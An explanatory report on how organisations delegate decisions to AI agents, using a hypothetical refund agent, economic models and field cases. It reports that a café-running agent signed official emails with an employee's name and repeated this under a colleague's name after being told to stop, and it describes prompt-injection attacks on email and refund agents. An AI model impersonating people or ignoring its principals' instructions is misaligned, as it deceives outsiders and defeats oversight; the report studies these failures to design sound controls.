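# How organisations delegate decisions to AI systems, and who answers for them

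## What does it mean to let an AI system decide for an organisation?

An organisation delegates a class of decisions to an AI system when it lets the system make them in its name without a person approving each one first. Companies and public bodies do this with AI agents, which pursue a goal by choosing and taking actions through software tools, rather than only producing text or numbers, as a chatbot or a credit-scoring model does. The agents' jobs are often narrow, such as filing expense claims, closing help-desk tickets or paying refunds. Delegating to them raises an old management problem, which is that whoever hands over a decision gives up some control of it but still has to answer for the result.

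### One refund agent, three arrangements

A hypothetical retailer receives 10,000 refund requests a month. One customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and attaches a photograph. The retailer has to find the order and check the returns policy before it can pay or refuse. It could use an AI agent for this in three ways.

The agent can read the message, find the order and draft a note for an employee: the kettle cost €64, the customer bought it twelve days ago, the photograph shows damage, and a refund looks due. The employee then decides and enters the payment. Alternatively, the agent can decide and prepare the payment, which waits until the employee presses a button. The agent can also decide and pay without anyone checking.

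With the move from drafting to approval, the employee checks a decision instead of making it. She can still stop any payment, but she starts from a finished answer that takes one click to accept and work to reject. The move from approval to payment removes her from the act that commits the money. Bucci and Lu's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from a standards body for digital identity, draws its main distinction at this point. In its account, a system that advises influences a decision, but it exercises authority only when it commits resources or changes the state of its surroundings.

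Letting an AI system act also makes errors harder to catch before they take effect. An employee may catch a bad note, but a bad payment has already gone out, and an agent that misreads the returns policy will keep paying wrongly until someone notices. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe this shift from failures of advice to failures of action in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from staff at the oil company ExxonMobil. They add that once people stop supervising individual steps, failures come more often from how people specified the task than from how the agent carried it out.

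The retailer decides to let the agent approve and pay refunds of up to €200 by itself. This covers 8,500 requests a month, and the agent passes the other 1,500 to a person.

### Capability, permission, authority and autonomy

When people ask what an AI agent "can" do, they may mean its capability, permission, authority or autonomy. Capability is what the agent is technically able to do, such as judging damage from a photograph or composing a valid payment instruction. Permission covers which systems accept its login and for which operations. Authority is what the organisation has mandated it to decide. Autonomy is how far it chooses its own steps without human direction.

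At the retailer, the agent can have capability, permission or authority without the others. The model behind the agent could write a correct instruction to pay €5,000, but the payment system would reject it, so the agent has only the capability. Suppose an engineer connects the agent through a shift supervisor's account, which can pay up to €2,000. The agent now has permission to make a €900 refund that nobody authorised. Conversely, if the finance director signs the mandate on Monday and the IT department opens the access on Thursday, for three days the agent has authority it cannot use. The agent may also have both the mandate and the access for a job it does badly, such as telling a cracked casing from a scratched one in a blurred photograph.

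Autonomy also varies independently of authority. An agent that searches courier records, queries the warehouse and compares past claims in whatever order it picks has a good deal of autonomy, but it has no authority over refunds if it only writes a note for an employee. A twenty-line script that pays every claim under €200 when the parcel came back within 14 days has authority over thousands of decisions, even though it makes no choices of its own.

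Security specialists treat unnecessary access as a weakness in itself. OWASP, a software-security non-profit, includes excessive agency in its list of risks in large language models (LLMs). Its entry, *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, divides the problem into excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. In its example, a developer builds an assistant to summarise a person's email but chooses a plug-in that can also send mail. A malicious incoming message could then trick the model into forwarding private information to an attacker. Any one of three changes would block this: a plug-in that can only read mail, a login that only permits reading, or a rule that the user must personally press "send". Excessive agency has since moved from sixth to third place in OWASP's ranking, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

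Even careful access settings capture only part of a mandate. The retailer may have authorised refunds up to €200 for faulty or returned goods, while the payment system checks only the amount. A €150 goodwill payment to an angry customer who returned nothing would pass that check but fall outside the mandate. Bucci and Lu call this gap a persistent problem and think it is worse for machines than for people, because a human delegate who is unsure of the limits can stop and ask. An agent can too if its designers build it to pause on ambiguous cases, but then the retailer depends on the agent to recognise the ambiguity.

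*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) formally distinguishes an agent's capability from its authority. *K* is the set of actions the agent can technically produce, given its model, tools and credentials. *A* is the ceiling of authority that a principal (the person or body that delegates) has declared. The agent's effective authority always lies within *A*, and enlarging *K* does not enlarge that authority. If the retailer installs a better model that handles €2,000 claims without a mistake, the limit stays at €200 until somebody with the right to raise it does so. The agent's own certainty does not give it more authority either. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes between a system's confidence, its proven reliability, and whether its recommendation deserves delegated authority in the case at hand.

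It is less clear how far autonomy can be separated from capability and reach in practice. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. They describe an agent that has only a calculator and runs all day unsupervised, and another that has many tools but keeps consulting its user. Zheng and colleagues treat capability as an upper bound on autonomy, so an organisation may give a strong system little autonomy but should not give a weak system a lot. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, go further and say that autonomy is coupled to the reach of an agent's tools. The less often a person is there to correct errors, the less the tools should be able to affect. These positions are compatible, since Feng and colleagues describe what a designer could build, and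 Safin and Balta describe what a careful designer would build. Safin and Balta put payments in their highest category of reach, together with final submissions and changes to official records, because they are hard to undo. By that measure even a €20 refund belongs in the highest category, and it is the retailer's spending limit that restricts how much the agent can affect.

### Formal and real authority

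The approval arrangement gives an employee the last word, but how much protection this provides depends on what she knows. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for instance, formally control a board of directors but often have little influence over what it does.

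In their model a principal and a subordinate both look into a set of possible projects. She learns the facts with probability *E*, at a cost that rises the more she learns, and he learns them with probability *e*. If she is informed, she picks her favourite project, worth *B* to her. If only he is informed, she approves what he proposes, because a guess of her own would probably do worse. She then gets α*B* on average, where α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well his favourite suits her. Her expected payoff is

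*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − the cost of *E*.

The subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, although she could overrule him every time.

The effect can be strong, as an invented refunds example shows. Suppose the agent always has a proposal (*e* = 1), its proposals are worth on average 95% of the best decision (α = 0.95), and the supervisor looks into one case in ten herself (*E* = 0.1). The agent then controls nine outcomes in ten. If she looked into half the cases, the average decision would improve from 95.5% to 97.5% of the best possible, which may not justify the extra hours. In general, the return on checking is *B*(1 − *e*α), so it shrinks as the proposals get better. On these numbers, a supervisor who approves without reading is behaving sensibly, at least as long as the average does not hide a rare and very expensive mistake. Aghion and Tirole list overload and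 urgency among the conditions that push real authority downwards, and a refunds team faces both after a big sale.

Part of the theory fits software badly. The subordinate in the model cares about his career and perks, and he works harder to find good projects if he knows that nobody will overrule him. This incentive is one of the paper's two main reasons for delegating formally, but an AI refund agent doesn't need it. The part about information does carry over.

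An AI system can also shape a decision by choosing which options a person sees. Suppose a customer wants €640 back for a faulty washing machine, and an AI agent passes the case to a supervisor with a summary and two options, refund or repair. She picks repair and signs. A replacement might have pleased the customer more and cost less, but the agent didn't list it, and with forty cases waiting, she chose from the options she was given. Park (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off.

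Park also traces some of that authority outside the organisation, to the developer, the company that builds the model and chooses which values to train it towards. The deployer, the organisation that uses the model, can change the instructions and the workflow but not that training. Park tested several models, including versions of Meta's Llama from before and after this training, on 20 business scenarios with two options each. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. No managers received these recommendations, so the experiments are evidence that the range of recommendations narrows, but they don't show how often a manager would consider options outside that range.

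### Levels of autonomy

Regulators and companies often sort AI systems into ordered levels. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) lists five. It is a foresight paper that sets no policy, published by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the UK regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications. The right-hand column below applies these levels to the retailer.

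| Level | What the system does | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Carries out one request, with no initiative, memory or outside action | Summarises a complaint |
| Assistant | Plans a few steps, uses approved tools and proposes the next move; a person executes it | Drafts a refund decision |
| Operator | Runs a bounded workflow from end to end once a person has authorised it | Decides and pays refunds up to €200 |
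| Collaborator | Starts and coordinates work without constant prompting; a person approves high-impact decisions | Notices a run of cracked kettles and prepares a claim against the supplier |
| Autonomous actor | Makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help | Sets the refund policy and manages its budget |

In March 2026 the DRCF put most practical deployments at the assistant and operator levels and described the two above as still largely theoretical.

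The ladder describes a system's autonomy fairly well, but it is a poor guide to how much authority the system has. An agent that pays €200 unaided is an operator, and so is one that pays €200,000. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by using separate scales for what a system is capable of and what the organisation allows it to do. They report that a data-engineering agent at ExxonMobil scored high on capability, but the company deliberately kept it lower on the permission scale. The ladder's labels can also mislead. The DRCF cites Feng and colleagues for its levels, but their five names (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer) describe the human user. An "operator" is therefore a fairly independent machine in the DRCF's scheme and a person doing most of the work in Feng and colleagues' scheme.

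Such scales derive from the ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea vehicles remotely, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces their development from there through later human-factors research to the levels of driving automation.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

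Delegating more of a decision to an AI system changes who does the work. People then disagree about who answers for it, partly because they use "responsibility", "accountability" and "liability" interchangeably. Responsibility is the broadest term. A person is responsible for a task when it is theirs to look after, and for an outcome when others can fairly blame or credit them for it. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it.

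Suppose that for a month the refund agent fails to apply the retailer's extended returns period and wrongly refuses refunds to 300 customers. The analyst who wrote the agent's instructions left the period out, and is responsible for the omission. The head of customer service never saw those instructions, but she is accountable because she has to explain the refusals to the board and may lose her bonus. The retailer is liable because it owes the customers their refunds.

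The UK Competition and Markets Authority's (CMA) guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), uses a very similar failure as an illustration. It makes a business "responsible" for an AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another firm designed or supplied the agent. The consequences are fines and compensation, so "responsible" here mostly means liable. Zheng and colleagues write about accountability instead. In their framework, an agent should never have more autonomy than the organisation is prepared to account for, and at the highest level accountability rests with the organisation that delegated. This leaves open which person in the organisation has to do the explaining.

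### Trust as a compliance layer, trust as a property of the design

A company needs grounds for trusting the system before it accepts any of this, and there are two broad ways to provide them. One is to add a layer of compliance around the system, in which the organisation writes policies, specialists sign off the project, and auditors review the results later. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) describes this arrangement, drawing on interviews with six officials at six German public agencies. Data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility each had a separate unit or officer, with considerable power and sometimes a veto. Project teams consulted them when something new came up, such as a new kind of data, and the officials interviewed did not generally think of governance as continuing after approval. Some admitted to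 trimming their projects before the compliance staff saw them. Six interviews are too few to show how common this pattern is.

The other approach treats trust as a property of the system's design. *AI Trust OS* (2026) proposes replacing people's periodic attestations with evidence that machines collect continuously. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026), which proposes its own enforcement system, argues that organisations have invested heavily in governance documents but built almost nothing to enforce them. Bucci and Lu warn that configuring a rule in a system does not guarantee that the system will enforce it.

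Under the compliance approach, the retailer would write the €200 limit into a refund policy, have the finance director sign it, and review 200 past refunds every quarter. Under the design approach, it would build the limit into the payment system, outside the model, so that a €201 payment from the agent's account fails whatever the model produces. The policy can include conditions that a payment system cannot test, such as whether a goodwill payment was reasonable. The payment system can stop a refund over the limit before the money leaves. A retailer can use both approaches, and somebody has to decide on the €200 limit before an engineer can build it in.

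## Which decisions should an organisation hand to an AI system?

The retailer's €200 limit sorts refund requests by amount, which is easy to program but a poor guide to how well a decision suits an AI agent. A €150 goodwill payment to an angry customer may be harder to get right than a €900 refund for a television that the warehouse has already logged as returned. The choice also depends on how reliable the AI is at that kind of decision and how much effort the employees working with it continue to make.

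### Properties of the task

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a conceptual framework from Google DeepMind, lists eleven characteristics of a task to consider when delegating it. Much of the paper concerns AI agents that pass work to other agents, but the list applies equally to a company delegating work to software. Four of the characteristics matter most for the retailer.

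Criticality is how important the task is and how severe the consequences are if it goes badly. Verifiability is how hard and costly it is to check the outcome. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, so it hardly matters who wrote it, but open-ended research needs either a trusted delegate or expensive supervision. Reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects. Tomašev and colleagues class making a financial trade, deleting a database and emailing an outsider as irreversible, and drafting an email as reversible. Subjectivity is how far success depends on preference rather than fact. For a subjective task, such as designing a logo, a person usually has to say what they want and respond to several attempts.

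The remaining seven are complexity, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, and contextuality, meaning how much background the task needs and how sensitive that background is. The table below applies the main four to decisions at the retailer. The framework has no fixed weights for combining them, so the last column is a judgement.

| Decision | Criticality | Verifiability | Reversibility | Subjectivity | Who should decide |
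|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a request to the right team | Low | High: the team notices a stray request | High | Low | AI agent |
| Refund €64 for a cracked kettle | Low | Fairly high: order, date and photograph are on file | Low once the money leaves | Low | AI agent, with checks on a sample |
| Make a €150 goodwill payment | Low | Low: no record can settle the right sum | Low once the money leaves | High | Employee, using the agent's draft |
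| Close an account for suspected fraud | High | Low: an honest customer can look suspicious | Partial: the customer may not come back | Moderate | Employee |

The kettle refund is hard to undo, but a single mistake costs at most €200 and anyone can check the refund against the file. The goodwill payment is just as hard to undo and costs about as much, but two sensible supervisors could disagree about whether €150 was right. The retailer couldn't tell which of them the agent should imitate.

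An organisation should judge how critical a class of decisions is by the combined effect of all of them, because an AI agent can repeat one kind of mistake thousands of times. Suppose a retailer's agent pays 8,500 refunds a month, averaging €60 each, and 2% are paid wrongly. The retailer loses €10,200 a month. Checking every request for three minutes would take 425 hours, which at €25 an hour costs €10,625, more than the errors do. At an error rate of 5%, the losses would be €25,500, and checking every request would pay for itself if it caught more than about 42% of the errors. The retailer therefore needs an estimate of the error rate to decide whether to check every request, and it has to check at least a sample to get one.

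The timing of the check matters too. Staff can move a misdirected request the next morning with almost no effort. If they discover after a month that they closed an honest customer's account, reopening it may repair little of the harm. When a decision is both serious and hard to undo, a check is most useful before the action takes effect.

### Splitting a task until each part can be checked

Tomašev and colleagues go further and make verification a condition of delegating. Under their rule of "contract-first decomposition", a delegator hands over a task only if its outcome can be checked precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each part can be checked by available means, such as automated tests. Some parts may go to people.

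At the retailer, the decision to close an account for suspected fraud can be divided fairly well into smaller tasks. The AI agent can count the customer's claims over the past year, compare the delivery address with those on closed accounts, and search earlier claims for the same photograph. An employee can confirm each result from the records in about a minute. She still has to judge whether the facts show dishonesty, and whether the retailer is sure enough to lose a customer over it. Dividing the decision further won't make that judgement checkable. An honest customer who lives in a large block of flats and has had three bad deliveries could fail every one of the agent's tests, even with accurate results.

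*Eluna* (2026) describes a warehouse system which shows that delegation can work well when people have already broken the work into steps. The AI agent monitors robotic conveyors, where one slow station can delay the whole building within minutes. It reads live dashboards, compares the figures with set thresholds and follows a written procedure with 63 steps and branching points. At one warehouse, it processed roughly 8,000 triggers, leading to 3,435 process alerts and 1,078 maintenance tickets. Specialists who reviewed its steps found that it followed the procedure correctly, and that the remaining errors came from gaps in the procedure or bad data. The system's builders reported these results themselves, but the pattern is plausible. People had made most of the hard choices when they wrote the procedure, and a mistaken maintenance ticket is easy to close.

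Splitting and checking tasks also takes time and money. Tomašev and colleagues accept a "complexity floor", below which short, predictable, low-stakes tasks should go ahead without the full process. The retailer would gain nothing from a formal specification and a separate check each time the agent labels a message "delivery" or "returns".

### When should the AI have the final say?

For many decisions, a person and an AI system both examine the case, and the organisation has to choose which of them decides. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's theory of formal and real authority to this choice. In this version, an AI does the principal's share of the investigating, and the principal gives the final say to either the AI or a human employee.

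The model uses these symbols:

- *B* and α mean the same as in Aghion and Tirole's model: the principal's favourite option is worth *B* to her, and the employee's favourite is worth α*B* to her.
- *b* is what the employee gains from his own favourite, and β*b* is what he gains from hers. Both α and β are above 0 and at most 1.
- *E* is now the probability that the AI finds the principal's favourite option.
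- *e* is the employee's effort, which is also the probability that he finds out what the options are worth. The effort costs him *g*(*e*).

As before, neither the principal nor the employee chooses an option without knowing what it is worth to them, and doing nothing is worth zero to both. At the retailer, the principal might be the head of customer service, who wants the remedy that keeps the customer at a reasonable cost, while the employee might prefer the remedy that involves the least paperwork.

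The principal first assigns the final say, and the employee then decides how hard to work. Whichever of the employee and the AI lacks the final say reports its findings, and the other one chooses. An employee with authority picks his own favourite if he has found it, and otherwise accepts whatever the AI has found. The principal's and employee's payoffs, *u*ₚ and *u*ₕ, are then

*u*ₚ = *e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB*

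*u*ₕ = *eb* + (1 − *e*)*E*β*b* − *g*(*e*).

If the AI has authority, the principal gets her favourite whenever the AI finds it, and the employee's findings count only when it doesn't:

*u*ₚ = *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

*u*ₕ = *E*β*b* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*(*e*).

The employee increases his effort until the added burden equals the added benefit to him. If *g*′(*e*) is that added burden, he chooses *e* so that *g*′(*e*) = (1 − *E*β)*b* when he decides and *g*′(*e*) = (1 − *E*)*b* when the AI decides. Both right-hand sides shrink as *E* rises, so he works less when the AI is better. The fall is steeper when the AI decides (unless β = 1), because his work then matters only if the AI finds nothing.

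For example, suppose *B* = *b* = 1, α = 0.9, β = 0.5 and *g*(*e*) = *e*²/2. The employee's favourite option is then worth 90% as much to the principal as her own favourite, while hers is worth half as much to him as his own. His effort is 1 − 0.5*E* if he decides and 1 − *E* if the AI decides. If the AI finds the best option 60% of the time (*E* = 0.6), the principal gets 0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.81 when the employee decides and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.74 when the AI decides.

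| AI's reliability *E* | Effort if the employee decides | Principal's payoff | Effort if the AI decides | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1.00 | 0.90 | n/a | n/a |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| 0.875 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The two arrangements break even at *E* = 0.875, and above that the AI should decide. (The working paper also prints a simplified test for this choice, but its exponent is inverted, so anyone reworking the example should start from the payoffs.)

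In the first row of the table, the principal gets 0.90 without any AI, which is more than she gets under either arrangement with an AI that is 60% reliable. That AI's help is worth less than the effort it discourages. On these numbers, she gains from having an AI only once *E* passes about 0.89. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may sensibly hold back its investment in a better AI. They also describe an "antagonistic" AI, biased towards options that the employee dislikes so that he works harder to avoid them.

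That conclusion depends heavily on assuming that effort is easy for people. With an effort cost of *e*²/2, an employee working alone always finds his answer, which favours the human side of the comparison. If that cost doubles, he finds it only half the time, and the principal gets 0.45 without an AI. An AI with 60% reliability then raises her payoff to just over 0.70 if the employee keeps the final say. The break-even point between human and AI authority stays at 0.875. A retailer with overloaded staff therefore has more reason to use an imperfect AI, but no more reason to give it the final say.

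The retailer would also need to estimate *E* separately for each kind of decision. An AI agent might decide correctly in 97% of cracked-kettle cases but only 70% of suspected fraud cases, so an average would be misleading for both.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, an AI that fails to find the best option makes no proposal. Real systems often produce a wrong answer that looks like a right one. Suppose the AI with 95% reliability acts wrongly in the other 5% of cases, and each wrong action lowers the principal's payoff by 2, twice what a right decision adds. Her payoff under AI authority falls from 0.95 to 0.85. If the employee decides and works as hard as before, she gets about 0.88, because he relies on the AI only when his own search fails. She now does better if the employee decides, although the AI's success rate hasn't changed. The choice therefore depends on criticality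 as well as accuracy, so a high accuracy figure is not enough to justify delegating account closures.

The formulas also treat the employee's and the AI's failures as independent, so at *E* = 0.6 and *e* = 0.7, both fail in 12% of cases. But the cases that are hard for an AI system, such as those with a blurred photograph or a missing delivery record, may be hard for a person too. If the AI failed in every case where the employee failed, it would add nothing to his decisions, and the principal's payoff under human authority would drop from 0.81 to 0.63. Testing staff and AI separately will not reveal this overlap, so a company has to compare their mistakes on the same cases.

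The basic model assumes that the AI shares the principal's preferences. Athey and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the AI recommend an inferior option at a fixed, known rate. This covers a biased AI system, but not one that pursues a different goal from the principal's and behaves well while she measures its reliability. The model also omits liability, so the retailer would have to add any compensation or fines to the loss from a wrong action.

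### AI-led job interviews

Some of the best field evidence comes from a company that split a decision between an AI and its staff. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran a randomised experiment with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer-service workers in the Philippines for large American and European companies. An AI voice agent interviewed applicants by phone, following the same guide as the firm's recruiters. Recruiters then reviewed the recording, the transcript and a standardised test, and decided whether to make an offer, regardless of whether the AI or a recruiter had done the interview. The AI told applicants at the start of the call that a person would review the interview and make the decision.

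The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. The experiment assigned 40,103 of these to the AI, 13,557 to a human interviewer and 13,396 to a group that could choose. As the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) points out, the headline results compare only the first two groups, which together had 53,660 applications.

Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of applicants in the AI group and 8.70% in the human group, a relative increase of 12%. In the AI group, 6.62% of applicants started the job and 5.42% were still there a month later, compared with 5.63% and 4.62% in the human group. The firm's recruiters had mostly expected the AI's interviews to be worse. Laxer standards probably don't explain the extra offers, because among applicants who accepted an offer, those in the AI group were also more likely to start and to stay.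 In a revision of the paper a year later, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) added that the extra hires did not come with lower productivity.

The AI seems to have gathered information more consistently. Its median interview covered nine of fourteen possible topics, compared with five in interviews conducted by people. But the system broke down in 7% of its interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to talk to an AI. When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI, and they had lower test scores on average than those who picked a person.

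Recruiters who interviewed an applicant also judged that applicant, whereas AI-led interviews went to a recruiter who had not been on the call, so some of the difference in results could come from having a fresh judge. Recruiters also took about twice as long to review the AI-led interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, but this is hard to interpret because they were hearing those conversations for the first time.

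The experiment supports delegating a structured conversation that leaves a full record and can be repeated if it goes wrong. It did not test an AI that chooses whom to hire. AI may also be less suited to other kinds of conversation. Jabarian and Henkel cite a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues in which AI callers were less effective than people at collecting debts.

### An AI-run shop and café

Andon Labs, a startup that studies AI safety, has delegated far more. In 2026 it put AI agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, mainly to find out how they fail. It signed a three-year lease for the shop and gave an agent called Luna a $100,000 budget, a corporate card and the instruction to make a profit. Luna is built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent designed the brand, chose the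 stock, set the prices and hired the staff. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's site in the agent's voice, describes dozens of daily decisions on orders, prices and schedules, most made without human input. Strategic questions go to people the post calls "the Board".

By August the shop had made sales but no profit. The agent's poor decisions included ordering too many candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). It was also slow to deal with an employee who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It gave warnings and arranged training, but did nothing more until Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. It then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation.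 Headlines credited the AI with the firing, although people had prompted the recommendation and made the final decision. Andon Labs also legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay.

The café opened in mid-April with a budget of about $21,000 and was run by Mona, an AI agent based on Google's Gemini. The agent did some of the work well, arranging electricity and internet, obtaining a permit for outdoor seating and hiring two baristas. It also sold a customer 300 free-coffee codes for $952, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. The café took in 44,000 Swedish kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks.

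Its purchasing was much worse. The agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. It also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. It missed the main wholesaler's deadlines five times and then paid for emergency deliveries. It once placed ten orders with a single supplier within 48 hours. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs, who blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Once an old order drops out of that window, the agent has no memory of placing it.

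Andon Labs had authorised the agent to buy stock, so all of these purchases were within its mandate, and each was cheap enough to look harmless. They were also easy to check, since a barista could have told the agent about the stove and a stock list would have shown the gloves. A spending limit like the retailer's would have allowed most of them. But the agent also signed emails to the city's alcohol-licensing office with the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials answer people faster. After the company told it to stop, it did so again under a colleague's name.

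Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that by early May the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of goods but had less than $5,000 of its budget left. Much of the spending went on setting up the business. Six months later the café's finances were no better. According to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026), it now makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and the fees for running the model often match or exceed the day's revenue.

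Neither business has a comparison group, and plenty of cafés with human managers lose money in their first year. *AutoVend* (2026) compares five AI agents with a fixed set of inventory rules in simulation. Each agent ran 20 vending sites for 180 simulated days, handling stock, purchasing and delivery delays, and four of the five did worse than the rules. This is modest evidence, since it comes from three runs per model in one simulated environment. Still, the alternative to an AI agent is sometimes a short program rather than a person, and a program is enough for a task like restocking gloves when the box is nearly empty.

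The Stockholm experiment also affected people outside it. The agent sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel its own mistakes, and the police sent back its first application for outdoor seating, which included a sketch of a street it had never seen. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, argues that this steals time from people who never agreed to take part, and that a person should approve any outgoing action that affects others. That rule would be expensive for the retailer, because every refund affects a customer and so would need a person's approval. But the objection does show that an assessment of criticality is incomplete if it counts only the organisation's own losses.

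Andon Labs has since divided decisions between people and AI differently in a vending business it is running with the developer of an AI model called Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a setup in which the model manages its own inventory and deliveries, while controls outside the model cap its spending and require a person to approve bank transfers. People therefore control a costly and nearly irreversible step, and the AI handles routine buying. The spending cap and approval requirement would not have stopped the emails to the licensing office, which cost nothing to send.

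## How can limits on an AI system's authority be built into the system?

The spending cap in the Beam vending business works whatever the model decides, because it is outside the model. A retailer can place several such controls between a refund request and the payment, each to stop a different failure. Most of them could instead be written as rules in a policy document, but they would be weaker.

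### One refund, from request to payment

The refund agent has to log in to the retailer's systems before it can act on the €64 request for the cracked kettle. It should have its own identity, with its own account and cryptographic keys. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national cyber agencies, recommends this, along with a register of approved agents. Systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't on the register. If the agent uses a shift supervisor's login, the records will show that she issued the refund, and nobody can block the agent without blocking her too. A written ban on shared logins would let the retailer discipline the engineer responsible, but the payments would still be recorded under the supervisor's name.

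The agent's account should follow the principle of least privilege, with only the access its task needs. It has to read orders, photographs and courier records, and to refund an existing order to the card that paid for it. It does not need to change bank details or add a payee. In an attack called prompt injection, a complaint could contain a hidden instruction to pay another account, like the malicious email in OWASP's example. The model may follow the instruction, but the agent's account cannot make the payment. A policy against paying new accounts would only help if the model followed it instead of the hidden instruction. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) adds that a wrong permission can do more damage with an agent than with older automated accounts, because an agent may work across several systems in one task.

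Access should also expire quickly. An access key that expires after ten minutes is of little use to someone who finds it a week later. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency, warns that developers often give agents long-lived keys and leave the keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, where any person or program that finds one can use it.

The agent now proposes to pay €64. The proposal goes to an enforcement point, a component outside the AI model that allows, blocks or holds each action before it takes effect. It checks that the order exists, that the kettle cost at least €64, that the returns period is still open and that nobody has refunded the order already. This stops the payment if the model has misread a date or invented an order number. A policy alone would put the same rules in the agent's instructions, which a model usually follows but can get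 wrong. Bucci and Lu say that an enforcement point should refuse whenever it cannot confirm that an action is authorised, including during a network failure. If the order database is down, the customer has to wait. The agent must also have no other route to the payment system, or it could bypass the check.

The €200 limit covers only single payments, so the retailer also needs limits on totals. An agent could settle a €900 claim for a television with five permitted payments of €180. A limit on the total refunded per order would prevent this. A daily cap limits the loss from a software fault. The agent normally pays about 280 refunds a day, worth €17,000. If a fault made it pay €200 every second, it would spend €720,000 in an hour without breaking the €200 limit. A cap of €25,000 a day would stop it after at most 125 payments, or about two minutes. With only a written budget, the loss would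 grow until an employee looked at the account. The cap can also block valid refunds after a big sale, so someone must be available to raise it.

Some actions should wait for a person's approval. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) asks for explicit checkpoints on actions with a significant legal, financial, safety or reputational effect. At the retailer, the enforcement point would hold any refund above €200, and perhaps any refund on an account whose password changed an hour earlier. The cyber agencies insist that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. A written policy alone would leave that choice to the agent. The hold guarantees only that a person has the chance to review the refund, not that they will review it well.

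The kettle refund passes these checks, but the agent can create it as a pending refund that the payment system releases the next day. Staff can cancel it until then. Suppose an update makes the agent get one refund in ten wrong. An employee who checks 20 pending refunds at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.9²⁰), and she can then stop the rest of the batch. At an error rate of 2%, her chance is only 33%, so the delay is better at catching sudden faults than a low, steady rate of error. If the retailer had only a policy of regular checks, the employee would find the same mistakes only after the money had gone.

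The enforcement point also writes each decision to a tamper-evident log. A common design uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a text and that changes if anyone alters a single character. Each fingerprint covers the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁).

If someone changes the kettle refund in entry 500, the entry no longer matches its fingerprint, and hiding the change would mean recalculating every later fingerprint too. A person who controls the whole log could do that, so the retailer should regularly give the latest fingerprint to someone outside the company. The log stops anyone from hiding a bad payment by editing the record, though it does not prevent the payment itself. It also lets people check that the records are still the original ones, which a written duty to keep records does not.

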